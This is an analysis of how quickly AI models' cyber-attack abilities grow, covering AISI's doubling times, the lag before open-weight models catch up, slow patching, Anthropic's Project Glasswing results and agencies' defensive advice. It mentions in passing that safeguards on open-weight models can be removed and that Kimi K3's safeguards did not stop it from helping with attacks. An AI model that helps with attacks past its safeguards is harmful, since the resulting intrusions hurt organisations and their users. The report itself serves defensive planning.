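AISI nevertheless treats the results as a lower bound, because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. That bound holds only under these test conditions, and the models could do worse against a company that defends itself. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, long enough for a security team to notice and intervene, but AISI did not test whether one would.

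## How quickly cyber defenders must adapt

A company that strengthens its network against today's AI models will face better ones by the time it finishes. If the work takes L months and the cyber horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The table applies this rule to AISI's two doubling times, 8 months and 4.7 months. The last column uses 2.9 months, the approximate doubling time for models with a large token budget.

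| Time the defence takes | Doubling in 8 months | Doubling in 4.7 months | Doubling in 2.9 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | about 4-fold |
| 12 months | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold | about 17-fold |
| 24 months | 8-fold | 34-fold | about 300-fold |

The growth rate hardly matters for a project that takes a month, but for one that takes two years it matters more than almost anything else in the plan. A company can also use the rule to set a deadline. If the horizon doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8-fold during a 12-month project. The company would have to finish in seven months to face no more growth than that if the horizon doubled every 4.7 months.

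### Why attacks need not grow as fast as the horizon

How much a longer horizon raises a model's success rate depends on the rate it started from, so a horizon six times as long need not lead to six times as many successful attacks. On the curve METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.5, a 5.9-fold increase in the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by 2.8. A model that succeeded 20% of the time would then succeed 41% of the time, and one that succeeded 90% of the time would reach 96%. The curve for cyber tasks may be steeper or flatter.

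The number of attacks also depends on how many people want to attack, what they can gain and which defences they meet. AISI cautions that its doubling times do not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems.

Records of real attacks show no sixfold rise so far. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity counted about 200 software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of the flaws' publication. His figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194) were similar. These counts may still rise, because evidence of an attack often surfaces months later. Developers had also restricted access to the strongest models.

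The sudden jumps on AISI's simulated networks suggest that the number of successful attacks could also grow faster than the horizon. The planning rule is therefore useful for deciding how soon to review a defence, but not for estimating losses.

### How much notice open-weight models give

Defenders also need to know how long only a few people will have access to a new AI capability. Open-weight models matter most because users can remove their safeguards and run them without the developer being able to monitor their use. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

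The lower figure comes from AISI's short exercises, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

If a defence takes L months and open-weight models lag the best closed models by G months, a defender who starts on the day a closed model comes out will finish G − L months before an open-weight model catches up. With a lag of four to seven months, a three-month job would be finished one to four months early and a 12-month job five to eight months late. To finish the 12-month job in time, the defender would have to start before the closed model came out. If the defender started on release day instead, open-weight models would by the end of the job have a horizon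 two to three times as long as the best closed models had at the start, assuming a doubling time of 4.7 months.

GPT-6 Astra, the first model to get through AISI's hardened network, came out in September 2026. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. That estimate is uncertain because AISI measured the lag on models that matched the frontier of February 2026 or earlier. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since.

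One early test suggests that those jumps are harder to copy. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, three months after Claude Mythos Preview. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by British and American government testers, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder reported that it still outperformed GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The result is consistent with a lag of more than three months but does not show how long the lag is.

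The lag is also an average, and some abilities spread sooner. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) reported in April that researchers had already used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's methods of finding flaws. It concluded that it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors lag the frontier by many months. Defenders get no advance notice if an attacker gets around a closed model's safeguards.

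Cost is less of a barrier to attackers than it was. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro was the least capable of the four on that test.

### Attackers already move faster than most patches

Attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* puts the average for 2025 at minus seven days, meaning attackers often struck before there was a patch, an update that repairs the flaw. Kutscher's figures come from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

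A few very early attacks can make the average negative even if attackers exploit the typical flaw after its patch. Garrity instead used the median time from a flaw's official publication to its exploitation, which fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. He also found that attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. In both sources, a sizeable share of attacks come too early for even an immediately installed patch to prevent them.

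Organisations have meanwhile become slower to patch security flaws. The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and the 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier.

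A growing workload explains much of this decline. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 16 of the listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11. Multiplying each number by the share fixed that year gives about four fixed flaws in both years. This estimate is crude because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations fixed about as many flaws as before while the list grew.

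AI's contribution is less clear. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that attackers' use of AI has cut the time defenders have from months to hours. Garrity's median is 80 days, so hours are still the extreme case. Kutscher attributes most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

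A time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows by only 23% during a 43-day patching delay. Most of the danger in that delay comes from attackers who can already exploit the flaw, so faster patching would reduce risk even if AI models stopped improving.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities before the company released a model like it to the public. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join. OpenAI planned to use its Daybreak programme to widen access to GPT-6 Astra and loosen the model's cyber safeguards for defenders.

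Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

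Anthropic also searched for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The table shows what had happened by 22 May to the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious. The count of reported flaws includes some that maintainers asked to receive before they had been checked.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---:|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
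| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Part of the drop at the end was due to timing, since most maintainers had only recently received their reports. But the numbers were still low several months later. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* examined the public ledger when the project was nearly five months old. Anthropic then claimed 26,153 findings of all severities, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, still less than 2% of the claimed findings.

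Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings it checked were real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. Those 247 are 9% of the ledger, as expected if Anthropic's claim is right, but 55% of the findings with a final outcome. The true error rate probably lies between 9% and 55%, because maintainers can reject a bad report faster than they can fix a real flaw.

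Claude's severity ratings look less reliable. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Overrating wastes the maintainers' time, because they cannot tell from the rating which reports to read first.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic says in its report that publishing details before users have installed a patch would put those users at risk. That is a good reason for delay, but until the details come out, outsiders cannot check most of the 26,153 findings.

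### The slowest step

For open-source software, the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to having people check the model's findings. If Anthropic kept adding to its ledger at the pace of the first five months, it would need more than three years to get through the remaining 23,400 findings. The next step is writing the repair, which Anthropic says takes an average of two weeks for a serious flaw. Some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly because they cannot keep up.

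Companies that own their code patch flaws much faster, because they do not need to persuade an outside volunteer to accept a bug report. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

For those who only use the software, testing and installing updates take longest. Verizon's median of 43 days covers both steps and is about three times the average repair time of two weeks. Some of the delay is deliberate, because companies test updates to make sure a faulty one doesn't stop a production line or a hospital system.

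Industry disclosure rules allow for these delays. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if that is sooner. The median time to install a patch is 43 days, so nearly half of organisations would still be exposed when the details appear. If the patch takes the full 90 days and installation another 43, the flaw stays open for 133 days, or 4.4 months, which is longer than the low end of the open-weight lag.

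Finding flaws more efficiently makes the last step, installing patches, harder. Anthropic noted that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Garrity reports that 45% more flaws were published worldwide in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. A team that can install 100 patches a month but receives 145 falls 540 patches behind in a year. Unless the team can tell which patches matter, the extra discoveries may not make it safer.

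### What national agencies tell organisations to do

NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), issued in June by the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave the timeline as "not years, it is months". CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available "within the year", but that the statement did not specifically cite classified sources. This forecast is consistent with AISI's lag of four to seven months.

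The same month, CISA (2026) replaced its patching rules for US federal agencies. It now ranks flaws by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. According to Smith (2026), agencies have three days to fix flaws that rate worst on all four measures and can fix less dangerous ones later.

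The median Verizon measured is 14 times as long as three days, so few organisations could meet that deadline for every flaw. Ranking the flaws makes it feasible for a few of them. In certain cases, CISA also requires agencies to check whether someone broke in before the patch was installed, which makes sense because attackers often exploit a flaw before it is patched.

The new rules illustrate the planning problem. CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to comply. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same deadline for its matching rules. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 2.4-fold in that time.

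Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects a "patch wave". It advises organisations to patch the devices at the edge of their network first and then work inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency also wants updates installed by default, except on safety-critical systems.

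Most of the other advice predates AI. New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC NZ (2026), still regards effective security controls as the best defence. The Australian government told its departments that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. ASD says good supporting software can get strong results from widely available models, but warns that attackers can use the same combination.

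### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can run the same models as attackers, and they have two advantages. They can search their own code before they release it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. So far there is little sign that attackers exploit AI-found flaws more often than others. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity traced to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of flaws in general. Garrity concludes that defenders currently gain more from access to frontier models than attackers do.

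His comparison covers reported flaws, which defenders have a chance to repair. It cannot include flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret, so it probably makes the defenders' position look better than it is.

Searching for flaws first protects a company more if an attacker's search would find the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a company uses a model to find 90 of them and repairs them all. If an attacker's model can find only those same 90, the attacker finds nothing. If the attacker's model also finds 90% of flaws but the two searches are independent, the attacker finds about nine of the ten that remain, and one may be enough for an attack. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is some evidence of overlap. Overlap favours whoever acts first, but it also makes a backlog of known, unrepaired flaws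 more dangerous, because attackers are likely to find the same ones.

Old systems favour attackers because some no longer receive updates, and their owners cannot always replace them quickly or switch them off. When AI finds flaws in such a system, nobody will repair them. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer in the long run but sees added risk in the years when models find flaws quickly and people patch them slowly. The length of that period depends more on how quickly people install patches and replace old systems than on the models.

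Defences inside a network can still stop or slow an attacker who gets in. ASD noted in April that Mythos Preview often failed when it met a divided network. GPT-6.2 Astra, however, got through AISI's hardened range in about 15 hours. Nobody answered the alarms in that test, but many real alarms also go unanswered for a long time. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers had been inside the network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, about 22 times as long as the model needed.

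### Preparations for any growth rate

Some preparations are useful whether the horizon doubles in three months or stops growing, because they address weaknesses that attackers used in 2025. Defenders can quickly patch systems exposed to the internet and disconnect those that don't need to be exposed. Requiring a second proof of identity at login helps when a password leaks, and dividing a network into separate parts limits the damage when attackers exploit a flaw that nobody knew about.

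Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* recommends a separate, isolated environment for restoring systems, because extortion gangs now try to destroy ordinary backups. Recovery plans should also allow for the complete loss of the main system that manages identities and logins. Mandiant also advises keeping logs for much longer than the usual 90 days. In one group of espionage cases, the intruders stayed an average of 393 days, so a company with 90 days of logs could not find out how they got in. A team that practises responding to minor alarms will be better prepared for a fast attack, whether a person or a model carries it out.

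Many of these measures take weeks or a few months, which is less than the open-weight lag, so a defender who starts them when a new closed model appears can finish before an open-weight model matches it. The exploitation figures are still a good reason to start sooner.

Defenders need a forecast to plan projects that take longer than the lag. Replacing an old system may take two years, in which the horizon grows eightfold at AISI's slower rate and 34-fold at the faster one. The NCSC's long-term advice to software makers is to adopt designs that prevent common memory errors. These designs also take years to reach users. At the slower rate, a company might wait for the next regular replacement, while at the faster one it would replace the system sooner. If progress then slowed, the company would have spent the money early but would still have a safer system.

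Automating defence is a harder choice, because software that can disconnect machines without human approval will sometimes disconnect the wrong one. A staffed security team has time to interrupt an attack that takes 15 hours. But GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, and if speeds kept increasing like that, only such software would be fast enough. A hospital has good reason to wait until attacks are that fast before using it, whereas an online shop may lose little by using it now.

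When a long project depends on an uncertain forecast, a temporary measure can reduce the harm if the forecast is wrong. A company can disconnect an old system from the internet this month, limit who can reach it and replace it later. Isolation makes the system less convenient to use and will not stop every attacker, but it protects the system during the two years when the forecasts differ most.
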